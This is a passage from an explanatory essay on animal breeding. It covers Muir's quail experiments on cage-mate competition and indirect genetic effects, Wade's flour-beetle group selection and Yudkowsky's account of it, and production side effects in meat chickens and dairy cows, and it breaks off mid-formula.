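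These figures are corrected versions of Muir's 2005 estimates, which Flutre (2023), in *Presentation of "Incorporation of Competitive Effects in Forest Tree or Animal Breeding Programs"*, quotes as 33.7 for the direct variance, −5.5 for the covariance and 2.87 for the indirect variance. With the original estimates, the bracket is 33.7 − 82.5 = −48.8, a steep decline. Muir and colleagues later concluded that these estimates were inflated because cage mates also affect each other in ways that are not inherited, which makes them resemble each other, and the first analysis had counted some of this resemblance as genetic. To correct the estimates, they assumed that the bias was about as large as in an earlier study, so whether the formula predicts a small gain or a large loss depends partly on that assumption.

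A stranger result comes from comparing two variances. The variance of the total breeding value is

24.6 + 2 × 15 × (−1.2) + 15² × 1.04 = 222.6,

while the variance of weight itself among unrelated cage mates is

24.6 + 15 × 1.04 + 124.5 = 164.7.

The heritable variance is 1.35 times the visible variance because a bird's total breeding value counts its effect on a cage mate 15 times, which multiplies the variance of that effect by 15 squared, or 225. A bird's own weight reflects the effects of 15 different cage mates, which partly cancel out, so their variance is multiplied by only 15.

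Muir and colleagues use this surplus to explain why the hens' early response exceeded the selection differential. The surplus shows that a population can contain more heritable variation than appears in its members' scores, but it doesn't fully explain the hens' response. A cage's average equals the average total breeding value of its members plus a non-genetic remainder, so under the group selection formula in *Associative Effects*, the response can approach the selection differential but not exceed it. If Muir measured the differential in cage averages, the excess must have another cause, such as chance or improving conditions in the shared cages.

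### Selection with and without cage mates in the score

In his 2005 *Genetics* experiment, Muir made the quail compete. According to Flutre's summary, each cage measured 61 by 61 cm, with only 15 cm of trough. The birds got 240 grams of feed once a day, enough for all 16 if none was wasted, but in some cages dominant birds kept others from the feeder. Muir left their beaks untrimmed. He used the first generation to choose the number of birds per cage and the next two to estimate the variances.

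Muir then selected two lines for weight at six weeks. In one he chose the birds with the highest estimated direct effects, and in the other he used an index that added 15 times each bird's estimated indirect effect to its direct effect. His abstract, which accompanies Purdue News' *Happy and passive means more productive animals* (2005), gives the results over 23 hatches, or about six generations. The index line gained 0.52 ± 0.25 grams per hatch, about 12 grams in all. The line selected on direct effects alone lost 0.10 ± 0.25 grams per hatch, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

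With the selection intensity of Muir's later experiment, his original estimates predict a loss of roughly 0.8 grams per hatch. The corrected estimates predict a gain of about 0.1 grams, which is within the margin of error of the observed change.

The estimated direct effects rose in both lines, and about twice as much in the line that Muir selected for them alone. That line still failed to get heavier. Its birds had better genes for their own growth, but they also held back their cage mates' growth more, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

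The quail experiment is closer to specification gaming than the case of the commercial hens, whose ancestors had been tested alone. A quail that took food from a neighbour raised its own score without raising the flock's average, and some birds scored well partly for this reason. However, Muir designed the competition into the experiment by giving every cage a fixed ration through a narrow trough. Birds with free access to feed would have less to gain from pushing others aside.

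Mortality rose by 0.32 ± 0.15 percentage points per hatch in the line selected on direct effects and fell by 0.06 ± 0.15 in the index line. The difference between the trends is statistically significant, but the fall in the index line is not. In a final test without feed restrictors, Muir found that birds from the index line needed 6.65 grams of feed per gram of growth, against 7.26 grams in the direct-effects line.

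The accompanying press release makes stronger claims than the abstract. According to the release, breeders choose the animals for their passiveness, and aggression and injuries fell dramatically within two generations. But the index used only weights and pedigrees, and Muir claims as an advantage of the method that breeders need not measure any new trait. Productivity also declined under conventional selection, according to the release, although the decline was well within the margin of error. With only one line per method, some of the difference between the two lines could also be due to genetic drift, meaning chance changes in which genes a small breeding population passes on.

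### Housing relatives together

The index requires good estimates of S, which are hard to get. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel tested a simpler remedy in the experiment they published in 2013. They used an ordinary BLUP model that ignored indirect effects and changed only which birds shared a cage. In one line, all 16 birds in a cage were half-siblings with the same father, while in the other, no two cage mates had the same father. Feed, crowding and selection intensity were the same in both.

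Housing hens in family groups made their cage totals a better guide to aggressive genes, and housing quail this way does the same for each bird's weight. A quail that drives strangers from the feeder gains weight, so selection on weight favors its genes. In a cage of half-siblings, many cage mates carry the same genes and drive it away too, so its weight also reflects how those genes affect others.

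Muir and colleagues recorded a weight of zero for any bird that died before weighing, usually because others had attacked it. The zero counts against the victim's family, which in a mixed cage may not be the killer's family. In a family cage, both birds belong to the same family, so the zero also counts against the killer's family.

The algebra agrees. If cage mates have relatedness r, and σ²_T is the variance of total breeding values, the response to selection on individual weight becomes

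R = i{rσ²_T + (1 − r)[σ²_D + (n − 1)σ_DS]}/σ_P

For half-siblings r is 0.25, so the quail estimates give 0.25 × 222.6 + 0.75 × 6.6 = 60.6, compared with 6.6 among unrelated birds. Family cages also make weights more variable, which raises σ_P, but the predicted response is still about eight times as large. If cage mates were clones, r would be 1 and a bird's own weight would reflect its total breeding value as fully as one record can. BLUP strengthens the effect further because it scores each bird partly on its relatives' weights, and in a family cage those relatives are its cage mates.

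Muir and colleagues selected quail for 17 overlapping cycles, with a hatch every three weeks and about five cycles to a generation. Average weight rose by 1.30 ± 0.31 grams per cycle in the line kept in family cages and by 0.13 ± 0.40 grams in the line kept in mixed cages, or about 22 and 2 grams in total. The theory had predicted 1.8 and 0.1 grams per cycle. In the second half of the experiment, 6.6% of birds in family cages died from fighting and cannibalism, compared with 8.5% in mixed cages. A bad batch of vitamins lowered weights in both lines in the sixth cycle, so it does not affect the comparison between them.

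Here too, individual selection among unrelated birds produced little gain in weight but did not clearly reduce it. Later accounts sometimes blur the difference between a failure to improve and a reversal. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014), a review Muir co-wrote, gives the mixed-cage result as a gain of 0.13 grams in one passage and calls it a negative response in another. Accounts also differ on the best-known clear reversal outside the quail work, Charles Goodnight's 1985 selection of individual thale cress plants for larger leaves. *Associative Effects* reports that the leaves got smaller, whereas Ellen and colleagues say only that leaf area did not respond.

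Family cages, the simpler method, produced a gain of 1.30 grams per hatch, significantly more than the 0.52 grams Muir had achieved with the index. Muir told Wilson in the Prosocial World interview that the index needs very accurate genetic estimates to work. A breeder who uses family cages doesn't have to estimate indirect effects. The drawback is inbreeding, since whole families tend to do well or badly together and the next generation may come from only a few of them. Muir and colleagues consider their method better in this respect than strict group selection, because it still ranks individual birds and so draws parents from more families.

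### Pigs, trees and other stock

Competition does not always have this effect. Ellen and colleagues collected estimates from many species. The first column of figures below gives ordinary heritability. The second gives the variance of the total breeding value divided by the variance of the trait, a ratio derived above as 1.35 for quail. The last gives the genetic correlation between an animal's direct and indirect effects.

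| Stock and trait | Ordinary heritability | With indirect effects | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quail, body weight | 0.16 | 1.35 | −0.24 |
| Crossbred hens, survival time | 0.05–0.06 | 0.17–0.26 | −0.83 to −0.37 |
| Pigs, growth (one study) | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Pigs, growth (another study) | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Cod, body weight | 0.24–0.34 | 0.41–0.43 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| Nile tilapia, harvest weight | 0.31 | 0.32 | −0.38 |
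| Mink, bite marks | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Eucalyptus, trunk diameter | 0.34–0.42 | 0.05–0.08 | about −0.9 |

Ellen and colleagues see no systematic pattern in the correlations, many of which, including those for cod, are not statistically different from zero. In mink the correlation is strongly positive, so animals that bite more are also bitten more. Selecting mink with few bite marks would therefore also select mink that bite less, so a breeder could safely ignore indirect effects.

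Eucalyptus is at the opposite extreme. Trunk diameter looks highly heritable, but a tree grows thick largely by taking light and water from its neighbours. When the estimates include each tree's effect on its neighbours, almost none of the heritable variation can be used to improve the stand. A forester who bred from the thickest trees would get better competitors and hardly any more wood. Contests for social rank are the limiting case. Every fight has one winner and one loser, so breeding from winners can't raise the average number of wins.

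Pigs have been the most disputed case. *Associative Effects* describes a 2008 study by Bergsma and colleagues of more than 14,000 pigs in pens of 6 to 12. For growth rate, they estimated a direct variance of 1,522 and an indirect variance of 51. But when they counted each pig's effect on all its pen mates, the heritable share of the variance rose from 0.21 to 0.71. For back fat, it rose only from 0.35 to 0.41, presumably because a pig can eat its pen mates' food but has less influence on where they store fat.

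Muir told Wilson that pig breeders had dismissed indirect effects because a series of papers found they were a small part of the genetic variance. He thought the researchers had misread their estimates, because each pig affects every other pig in the pen, and in a group of 16 an indirect effect is "15 times more important than the direct effect". That is true if the two effects are the same size, and *Associative Effects* makes the same criticism of several early papers. However, multiplying an indirect effect by the number of penmates also multiplies any error in the estimate. Muir's first quail estimates give a total heritable variance of about 514, more than twice the corrected figure, mainly because they put the indirect variance at 2.87, which was later corrected to 1.04.

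Multiplying by the number of pen mates can also mislead when groups differ in size. In an example from *Associative Effects*, an animal that eats 500 grams from a fixed supply takes 500 grams from the rest of the group whether it has three companions or thirty, so its effect on each one shrinks as the group grows. When a tree shades whatever stands under its canopy, however, its effect on each neighbour does not depend on how many there are. The breeder has to find out which pattern applies before using estimates from small pens to predict results in large ones. A second paper by Griffing, *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II* (1968), showed that if selection takes place in groups of one size and the results are judged in groups of another, neither individual selection nor the otherwise safe group selection can guarantee that the average won't fall.

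Later pig studies have given mixed results. *Indirect genetic effect model using feeding behaviour traits* found indirect effects on growth in Duroc pigs, but including them raised the heritable share only from 0.47 to between 0.51 and 0.55. In a direct test lasting one generation, researchers chose parents with high or low estimated indirect effects on growth, kept direct effects equal, and housed the offspring in pens of six. Ellen and colleagues report that the two groups did not differ in growth during fattening, although the estimates had predicted a difference. *Indirect Genetic Effects and Housing Conditions in Relation to Aggressive Behaviour* (Camerlink, Turner and colleagues, 2013) examined 480 of these offspring and found no difference in skin wounds or in how much the pigs fought each other.

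The selection did change some behaviour. Pigs from the high group bit each other's ears less, damaged tails less and were less aggressive when they rejoined familiar pen mates after a day among strangers. The difference between the groups' parents was fairly small after a single generation. The experimenters had also taken steps to limit harmful behaviour for the animals' welfare, which may have removed much of the harm that the selection was meant to reduce.

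### Selecting hens for their relatives' survival

Ellen and colleagues predict from estimated variances that, in crossbred laying hens, selecting the longest-lived birds from cages of unrelated hens would shorten average survival by 8.1 days per generation at a selection intensity of 1. The predicted change is zero if cage mates are half-siblings and a gain of 8.1 days if they are full siblings. In purebred hens, whose genetic effects on their own survival did not conflict with their effects on cage mates' survival, the same selection would add 9.7 days even among unrelated birds.

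Ellen and colleagues also describe a long experiment inside a commercial breeding company, which kept its breeding candidates in single cages, as usual. The researchers chose among these candidates by how long their relatives, with untrimmed beaks, survived in family cages. They selected one line for long survival over six generations and, in three of those generations, bred a short-survival line and an unselected control for comparison. The long-survival hens outlived the short-survival hens by 26 to 29 days in all three. Compared with the controls, they lived 13 days longer in the first generation and 19 days longer in the sixth, but died 12 days sooner in the fifth. Selection was weak because the company had to mate its birds before most of the survival records were in. Ellen and colleagues stress that deaths from cannibalism vary greatly with crowding, light and climate, and the hens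 moved between three locations during the experiment.

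## Flour beetles selected for small populations

Several years before Muir scored whole cages to breed better hens, the American evolutionary biologist Michael Wade scored whole groups of flour beetles to find out whether selection between groups could change a population at all. He counted the adults in each group and bred some lines from the groups with the most adults and others from the groups with the fewest. Yudkowsky's *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (7 November 2007) discusses the lines selected for small numbers, in which beetles ate each other's young. Wade's results support part of that account. The essay omits the lines he selected for large numbers, although they bear more directly on the dispute it describes.

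### The dispute over restraint

Before 1966 some biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards and Warder Allee, believed that predators limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. They thought foxes, for example, have fewer cubs than they could, because a population that bred without limit would eat all its rabbits and starve, and foxes from a restrained population would move into the empty territory.

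The difficulty lies inside each group. If some foxes have fewer cubs, the rabbits they spare feed everyone's cubs, including those of foxes that did not hold back. Genes for restraint therefore get rarer within every group, even if restrained groups outlast the others. Yudkowsky gives the condition for restraint to spread as

C/B < F_ST

C is the number of offspring an animal loses by showing restraint, and B is the number its neighbours gain. F_ST is the average relatedness between the animal and those neighbours. If a fox that shows restraint raises one fewer cub and its neighbours raise two more, C/B is 0.5, so for restraint to spread, the neighbours would have to be more closely related to the fox than ordinary brothers and sisters.

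Yudkowsky also cites a simulation in which altruism reduces an animal's fitness by 3% and a group of pure altruists is twice as fit as a purely selfish one. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of the animals that die. Under these conditions, altruists and selfish animals coexist. The altruists disappear if each group has 50 members or if altruism reduces fitness by 6%, and they disappear or nearly disappear if the benefit is halved.

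Several readers of the essay objected that animals do limit their breeding. Elephants have few young, and rabbits under stress reabsorb their embryos. But having fewer young can benefit the parent. A bird that lays four large eggs may raise more chicks than one that lays eight small ones. Yudkowsky points out in the discussion that George Williams, the leading critic of the older view, had explained apparent cases of restraint in this way. The dispute is about restraint that leaves a parent with fewer surviving descendants, for the benefit of others.

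Muir and colleagues write that selection between groups works best when groups are small, have closely related members, and rarely exchange migrants, and when no member of a failed group survives to breed elsewhere. Most biologists think this combination is rare in nature, but an experimenter can create it in a laboratory.

### Wade's experiment

Wade started each group with 16 adult red flour beetles (*Tribolium castaneum*) in flour, which is both their home and their food. After 37 days he counted the adults. To select for large numbers, he divided the largest group into as many new groups of 16 as it could supply, then did the same with the next largest, until he had replaced all the groups. To select for small numbers, he did the same but started with the smallest group. In a control series, every group founded one new group, so that selection could act only among the beetles within a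 group.

| Series | Groups that became parents | Average adults after nine rounds |
|---|---|---|
| High | Those with the most adults | 178 |
| Control | All | Near 50 |
| Low | Those with the fewest adults | 20 |

The high and low averages come from a later summary in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014). The control figure comes from the abstract of Wade's 1976 paper. He reports that the differences appeared quickly, often within three rounds, and that the control groups had averaged over 200 adults at the start.

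So the control groups lost about three quarters of their adults without being selected for small numbers. Wade attributed the fall to strong selection within the groups. Inbreeding may have contributed, since every group descended from a handful of founders, but the high groups began each round with just as few beetles and still averaged 178. If all three series started at about the same size, selection for large numbers mostly prevented the decline seen in the controls rather than making the groups bigger.

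The groups selected for low numbers shrank about tenfold, but the controls shrank about fourfold without any selection among groups. Wade's selection for small numbers therefore accounts for a further factor of about 2.5. He could not have reduced the numbers much further, because a group of 20 adults can supply founders for only one new group. At that size nearly every group has to become a parent, which leaves hardly any selection among groups.

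Yudkowsky introduces the experiment as an attempt to create conditions in which group selection overcomes individual selection. Goldsby and colleagues explain that a beetle that eats others gains an advantage within its group, while a group full of cannibals ends up with fewer adults. The low lines are therefore a poor test, because selection within groups and Wade's choice of groups both favoured cannibalism, which increased. In the high lines the two conflicted, and cannibalism decreased. Group selection overcame selection within groups only in the high lines, and the result was a kind of restraint, since the beetles ate fewer of each other's young.

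This argument assumes that cannibalism gives a beetle an advantage within its group. *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology* (Pointer, Gage and Spurgin, 2021) gives a reason to doubt this: beetle populations differ in how much they cannibalize, and the differences can persist for many tens of generations. One possible explanation is that cannibalism brings no net advantage. If so, some other trait reduced the control groups' numbers. The controls' collapse still shows that numbers tended to fall when nobody selected against the decline, so selection in the high lines had to counteract that tendency.

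### A similar experiment that failed

Selecting groups by their size does not always have an effect. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14* recounts that Wade's student Charles Goodnight reviewed the literature and concluded that group selection had worked in every laboratory experiment. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* (Baer, Travis and Higgins, 2000) then reported an exception.

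Researchers caught about 1,000 small fish from each of two rivers, one in Florida and one in South Carolina, and set up four lines selected for large populations and four for small. Each line had four tanks. Every six weeks the team counted the fish, kept those from the two fullest tanks in each high line and the two emptiest in each low line, then mixed the fish within each line and divided them among four tanks again. After six rounds, the high lines averaged about 160 fish per tank and the low lines about 143, a difference that was not statistically significant. The lines changed rank repeatedly during the experiment.

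When the breeder's equation is applied to groups, low heritability would explain this result, and Baer and colleagues estimated the heritability of group size as low and possibly negative. Their procedure probably helped to keep it low. They started each tank with around 44 fish and mixed the two chosen tanks every time, which erased much of the genetic difference between them. They did this to limit inbreeding, because a decline in population caused by inbreeding would not be an adaptation. Wade started each group with fewer founders, all from a single parent group, so a group's peculiarities could carry over to its descendants.

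### How a group could have fewer adults

In the 1976 abstract, Wade attributes the differences between his lines partly to changes in fecundity (the number of eggs laid), developmental time, body weight and cannibalism. The abstract does not give the direction of each change, but a change in any of these traits could lower the number of adults counted on day 37.

Developmental time is the least obvious. According to Pointer and colleagues, a flour beetle takes about 30 days to grow from egg to adult at 30 °C. If Wade's beetles grew at that rate, only eggs laid in the first week of a round could become adults before he counted them on day 37. If the young in one line took 33 days instead, only eggs from the first four days would mature in time, even if the females laid as many eggs as before and none were eaten. The group would look small when Wade counted it but could be crowded a week later.

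Fecundity is the trait most relevant to the essay's claim that the insects did not restrain their breeding. Wade's abstract does not support so definite a claim. If a change in egg laying contributed to the difference in population size, the low lines probably laid fewer eggs than the high lines. But they may not have laid fewer than the controls, since the difference could have come from the high lines laying more.

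Flour beetles also have the sort of trait that Wynne-Edwards's theory required. Their secretions build up in crowded flour, and females lay fewer eggs there. Pointer and colleagues mention evidence that this response has a genetic basis, so selection could in principle strengthen it. However, a female may also lay fewer eggs because she is in poor condition. Beetles that grow up in crowded flour are lighter and reproduce less well later, which may be why Wade's list includes body weight. If females in the low lines laid fewer eggs, that would therefore not prove that they were restraining their reproduction.

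Cannibalism rose in the low lines, as Yudkowsky reports, but accounts differ on which life stages ate which. Yudkowsky describes adults eating eggs and larvae. Baer and colleagues, citing a follow-up paper that Wade published in 1979 and a later one he wrote with David McCauley, attribute the evolution of population size to larvae eating eggs. In flour beetles generally, according to Pointer and colleagues, the number of adults depends most on adults eating pupae, the immobile stage between larva and adult. Egg laying and cannibalism are also hard to separate, because beetles that eat eggs go on to lay more, and counting the eggs left in the flour would understate how many the females had laid.

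### "Especially female larvae"

Yudkowsky adds that the adults ate "especially female larvae", and that this was to be expected. The book version of *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* cites only Wade's 1976 paper for the experiment, and that paper's abstract does not mention the sex of the victims. The detail may be a garbled version of a different finding, reported by Pointer and colleagues, that females are the more voracious cannibals.

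The sex of the missing larvae would have been hard to determine in any case, because young flour beetles are easiest to tell apart by sex as pupae, when their genitals differ visibly.

The preference for eating female larvae is also less obvious than the essay makes it sound. A round of 37 days leaves no time for grandchildren to mature, so eating a daughter lowers the count by one, just as eating a son does. Eating daughters could lower the next round's count further if Wade drew his founders without regard to sex, because the new groups would then have fewer females. But that advantage would come a round late, and selection could favour eating female larvae only if beetles could recognize them.

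One reader commented under the essay that its report of Wade's study was "not completely accurate". The abstract supports this criticism. It lists four causes, but Yudkowsky presented one of them as the whole explanation and added a detail with no clear source.

The more general point still holds, because Wade selected for population size without specifying how the beetles were to reach it. Anyone who expected only smaller broods would have missed the increase in cannibalism. Yudkowsky argues that biologists who believed in restraint started from an outcome they found beautiful and then looked for reasons why nature would produce it, without considering uglier ways to the same end. In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky jokes "oops the real result is cannibalism" about the expectation that optimizing for some criterion will produce lovely results.

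That criticism does not depend on cannibalism being the only cause, or even the main one. It is less secure as history, because the essay quotes nobody who predicted that Wade's beetles would breed less, and his procedure did not replicate what Wynne-Edwards had described. In the fox story, groups that breed too fast run out of food and die, whereas Wade discarded crowded groups whether or not their flour was running short. Yudkowsky writes of selection for small populations "resistant to famine", but Wade's criterion did not include famine, so the experiment cannot show what repeated famines would select for.

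### Whether the low lines are a case of gaming

Some readers have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same beetles, that the low lines prove group selection works. Wade selected for small groups and got them, and these readers think it doesn't matter that the beetles did it by eating each other. If the worry is that predators will wipe out their prey, they argue, a predator population that limits its numbers by cannibalism spares the prey as well as one that has small litters.

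They are right that selection between groups had an effect. Yudkowsky agrees, and writes in the discussion that one can create group selection in a laboratory and watch the results. The essay argues against the older belief that group selection commonly makes wild animals sacrifice their own offspring for the group. Small groups of cannibals don't support that belief, because a cannibal need not be sacrificing anything. Wade's high lines would have been a better example for these readers.

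Their argument also shows that the classification depends on the selector's goal. Wade wanted to know whether selecting groups by size would change their size, and he could answer that question whether the beetles ate eggs or laid fewer of them. His criterion and his goal were practically the same, so nothing was gamed. The result would also satisfy the owner of an infested flour store who wanted fewer adult beetles.

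Yudkowsky imagines a different goal, that the insects "live in quiet peace with enough food for all". For someone with that goal, the low lines are a clear case of specification gaming, because cannibalism made the count low and is incompatible with the peace that the count was supposed to stand for. But nobody running the experiment had this goal. The case therefore illustrates how a criterion can be met without fulfilling the wish behind it, but it is only loosely a record of this happening to an experimenter.

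If slower development contributed to the low counts, it would come closer to gaming the selection criterion under almost any goal. A group that is small only on the day of the count meets the criterion because of when the beetles are counted, and even the owner of a flour store, who wants fewer beetles, would not benefit.

### Beetles selected to survive on little food

Muir's doctoral research at Purdue also used red flour beetles, as he told Wilson in the Prosocial World interview. His supervisor, Earl Bell, used the species to test theories of long-term selection because a generation takes only about a month. Muir selected beetles for survival on limited food, and varied the group size while keeping the amount of food per beetle constant. Group size should have made no difference if the beetles did not affect each other, but Muir says that it mattered "profoundly".

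As he recalls, the selected beetles grew faster instead of becoming more frugal, so they pupated first and could eat the slower ones while these were still pupae.

Growing fast can be a disadvantage for a flour beetle. Dawson (1977), in *Evolutionary adjustment of developmental time in mixed populations of flour beetles*, describes dense cultures of the same species in which all the beetles are about the same age. The large larvae eat many of the earliest pupae, which could select strongly against fast development. The two accounts are compatible. The first beetles to pupate are defenseless for about four days while most of their companions are still hungry larvae, but those that survive to adulthood can then eat the stragglers. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on how crowded and hungry the beetles are, and on how closely their ages match.

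Muir gave his account decades after the work and without figures, so it is weaker evidence than Wade's counts. If accurate, it fits specification gaming better than the low lines do. A breeder who selects for survival on scarce food would normally want animals that need less food. Muir fixed the amount of flour, but the beetles also ate each other, and a beetle could survive that way. The trait would be useless to a breeder who wanted the whole population to survive on little food, because each survivor depends on eating others.

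## Chickens, cows and dogs bred for production or looks

Most unintended results of breeding are less strange than cannibalism in beetles. Breeders wanted chickens that grow faster and cows that give more milk, and they got both. But many of the chickens could not walk properly, and the cows became harder to get pregnant. These are side effects, because bad legs don't make a chicken heavier and infertility doesn't make a cow produce more milk.

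### Competition for resources or shared genes

*Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) drew on more than 100 studies of poultry, pigs and dairy cattle. The most striking harms were in meat chickens, which breeders had selected intensively and almost entirely for body weight at a certain age. The evidence was more mixed for pigs and cows, which breeders had selected less intensively, for more traits and over fewer generations.

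Rauw and colleagues attribute the harms to competition for the body's resources. An animal can use a unit of energy or protein only once, for growth, milk, reproduction or fighting an infection. Suppose a chick takes in 100 units of energy a day and puts 40 into growth, which leaves 60 for everything else. If selection raises growth to 60 units, a chick that now takes in 120 still has 60 left, but one that still takes in 100 has only 40. The second chick may do just as well as the first until it meets an infection or a heatwave. On this theory, traits missing from the breeding goal lose resources first, and the harm depends on the animal's environment. High-yielding Western dairy cows, for instance, can't maintain both their yield and their health in the tropics, where they face heat, disease and poorer feed.

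The rival explanation is that the traits share genes. A variant that speeds up growth may also change bones, appetite or immune cells, whether or not the animal is short of resources. The two explanations overlap, since competition for resources is one way a growth gene could reduce fertility. But the resource theory makes predictions of its own. Highly productive animals should use a smaller share of their energy to maintain their bodies, and animals bred to use less energy on maintenance should have worse health or fertility later.

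Douhard and colleagues (2021), in *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?*, checked both predictions against published studies of livestock and laboratory animals. They found little support for the first. To test the second, they looked at animals selected to need less feed per unit of product. These animals generally used less energy for maintenance, but they did not survive or reproduce any worse. More productive animals mostly just eat more. For example, milk yield per cow in the US doubled between 1970 and 2014, while feed intake rose by 70%.

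Some of the evidence fits shared genes better. When researchers selected the ancestors of modern chickens only for reduced fear of humans, the birds' resting metabolism rose and several growth-related processes became more active. Douhard and colleagues also suggest that immunity could decline on farms simply because antibiotics and clean housing allow birds with weak immune systems to survive and breed.

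None of this rules out competition for resources. An animal that takes in more energy has more for every function, which may hide a trade-off between them, according to *Genetics of energy allocation to growth in Angus cattle* (2026). Farmers also slaughter most livestock young, before any harm to later health could appear. For now, the resource theory is a poor way to predict what a particular breeding programme will damage.

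### Meat chickens

Researchers at the University of Alberta raised three strains of meat chicken on the same modern feed. One strain had not been selected since 1957 and another since 1978, and the third was the 2005 version of the Ross 308, a commercial strain. At 56 days, the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams. The newest strain also needed about a third less feed per gram of growth than the oldest, although the 1957 birds wasted some of their feed.

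Farmers now sell chickens at about five or six weeks, compared with 10 to 12 weeks in the 1950s, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* (2026). The main breast muscle makes up nearly 18% of a modern bird's weight at five weeks, about double its share in a strain that has not been selectively bred since the 1950s.

The largest survey of lameness, *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008), covered 176 British flocks. Shortly before slaughter, trained veterinarians scored the walking of about 51,000 birds from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). They gave 27.6% of the birds a score of 3 or worse, and studies with painkillers suggest that birds at that level can be in pain. About 3.3% could hardly walk or couldn't walk at all. The true rates were probably higher, since the companies had volunteered for the survey and farmers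 had already culled some of the lamest birds.

Later surveys also found a lot of lameness. *Lameness and its relationship with health and production measures in broiler chickens* (Granquist, Vasdal and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 19% of birds in Norway scored 3 or worse at 29 days old, about 11 days younger than the British birds. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (Riber and Wurtz, 2024) describes two Danish surveys, from 2016–17 and 2022. Walking ability worsened substantially between the two, in both conventional and organic flocks.

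Experiments can separate the effects of a bird's genes from those of its housing more easily than farm surveys can. In one experiment that Riber and Wurtz review, 27 to 39% of birds from fast-growing strains were obviously lame, compared with 10% of birds from a slower strain under similar conditions. In another, birds that reached 2.7 kg in 54 days walked worse than birds that took 81 days to reach the same weight, so weight alone does not explain the poor walking. Genes are not the only cause of poor walking. One of the British companies had 8.5% of birds at score 3 or worse on the veterinarians' first visits, against 23 to 30% at the others, and Knowles and colleagues found that birds walked better in flocks with more hours of darkness and more space.

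Fast growth also strains the heart, because large muscles need more oxygen. Riber and Wurtz cite estimates, now about 25 years old, that 17 to 35% of birds in fast-growing flocks had disturbed heart rhythms. When researchers cut the birds' feed to about 60% of what they would have eaten, the figure fell below 2%. This doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the resource theory, since the birds got healthier on less food. If they were short of a resource, it was more likely oxygen than food.

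A Danish study from August 2026, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death* (AL-Saeedi, Thøfner and colleagues), examined 2,508 birds that had died or been put down after their first week. It compared the fast-growing Ross 308, at two stocking densities, with the slower-growing Rustic Gold.

| | Rustic Gold | Ross 308, less crowded | Ross 308, more crowded |
|---|---|---|---|
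| Average age at slaughter | 41 days | 34 days | 34 days |
| Deaths after the first week | 2.17% | 2.31% | 1.92% |
| Enlarged heart, among dead birds | 20.1% | 34.1% | 34.7% |
| Fluid in the abdomen (ascites), among dead birds | 4.7% | 10.1% | 8.3% |

Of the dead birds, 81% showed signs of circulatory collapse, a broad diagnosis that includes fluid in the lungs. But only about 2% of each flock died after the first week, so fewer than two birds in 100 died this way. Enlarged hearts and ascites were more common in the fast-growing strain, as one would expect if growth strains the heart, but that strain's death rate was no higher. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* (2026) cautions that rapid growth does not inevitably lead to heart failure.

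### Hungry parents

The parents of meat chickens carry the same genes for growth but have to live for 60 to 70 weeks. If they ate freely, many would get fat and develop leg, heart and fertility problems. Farmers therefore restrict their feed, and some feed them only on alternate days (*The effect of feed and water provision strategies*, 2025). While the birds are growing up, farmers may give them as little as 20 to 25% of what they would eat by choice, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* (2026). The authority's *Welfare of broilers on farm* (2023) reports that all such parents face some restriction, and that it is more severe in faster-growing strains.

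Experiments on chickens selected for high or low weight at eight weeks suggest how selection for weight made chickens so hungry. When researchers force-fed day-old chicks from both lines, the low-weight chicks could take 150% more than they would have eaten voluntarily, while the high-weight chicks were already eating as much as their guts could hold. Damaging a part of the brain that controls appetite made low-weight hens obese but had no such effect on high-weight hens. Rauw and colleagues infer that selection for weight had already impaired the mechanism that makes a bird feel full.

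Hunger is harder to breed out than a bone defect because chickens have responded to selection for growth mainly by eating more. The appetite that makes young birds profitable also makes their parents hungry.

### Dairy cows

Dutch cows gave an average of 4,029 kg of milk per lactation in 1950 and 7,220 kg in 1996. A review that Rauw and colleagues cite found little or no association between high yield and poor fertility in data from before 1970, but one appeared more often in studies after 1975.

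A cow that has just calved usually uses more energy to make milk than she gets from feed, and makes up the difference from her body reserves. The shortage can disturb the hormones that control ovulation. In one study, cows first ovulated about ten days after the shortage was at its worst. The resource theory is most convincing here because researchers can measure the shortage and follow its effects.

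Long-term selection experiments make the size of the effect look less certain. In each of the three experiments below, researchers compared cows selected for milk yield with a control line.

| Breed | Records | Yield, selected and control | Days from calving to next pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein | 20 | 10,814 and 6,912 kg | 217 and 74 |
| Jersey | 1,056 | 6,594 and 5,528 kg | 110 and 99 |
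| Holstein | 625 | 9,100 and 6,883 kg | No significant difference in trend |

The alarming result comes from a study with ten cows in each group. Even in that study, the selected cows first ovulated only two days later than the others (31 days versus 29). They took much longer to come into heat (66 days versus 43), and the researchers suggested that high production suppresses heat behaviour rather than ovulation. A farmer who relies on that behaviour to time insemination would miss some of a cow's fertile days.

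Records from ordinary farms cover far more cows but are harder to interpret, because a farmer may wait longer before inseminating a good milker or give her more chances to conceive before culling her. Still, most of the genetic correlations that Rauw and colleagues list between milk yield and the interval from one calving to the next are substantial. For first-lactation cows, the correlations are 0.32, 0.55 and 0.66, so selecting for milk alone should lengthen the interval.

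### Selecting for two traits at once

Breeders can counter a harmful correlation by ranking animals on an index, which multiplies each trait by a weight and adds the results:

Index = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂

Let X₁ be a cow's genetic merit for milk and X₂ her genetic merit for fertility, each measured in standard deviations. Let r be the genetic correlation between them and i the intensity of selection. One generation of selection then changes the averages, again in standard deviations, by

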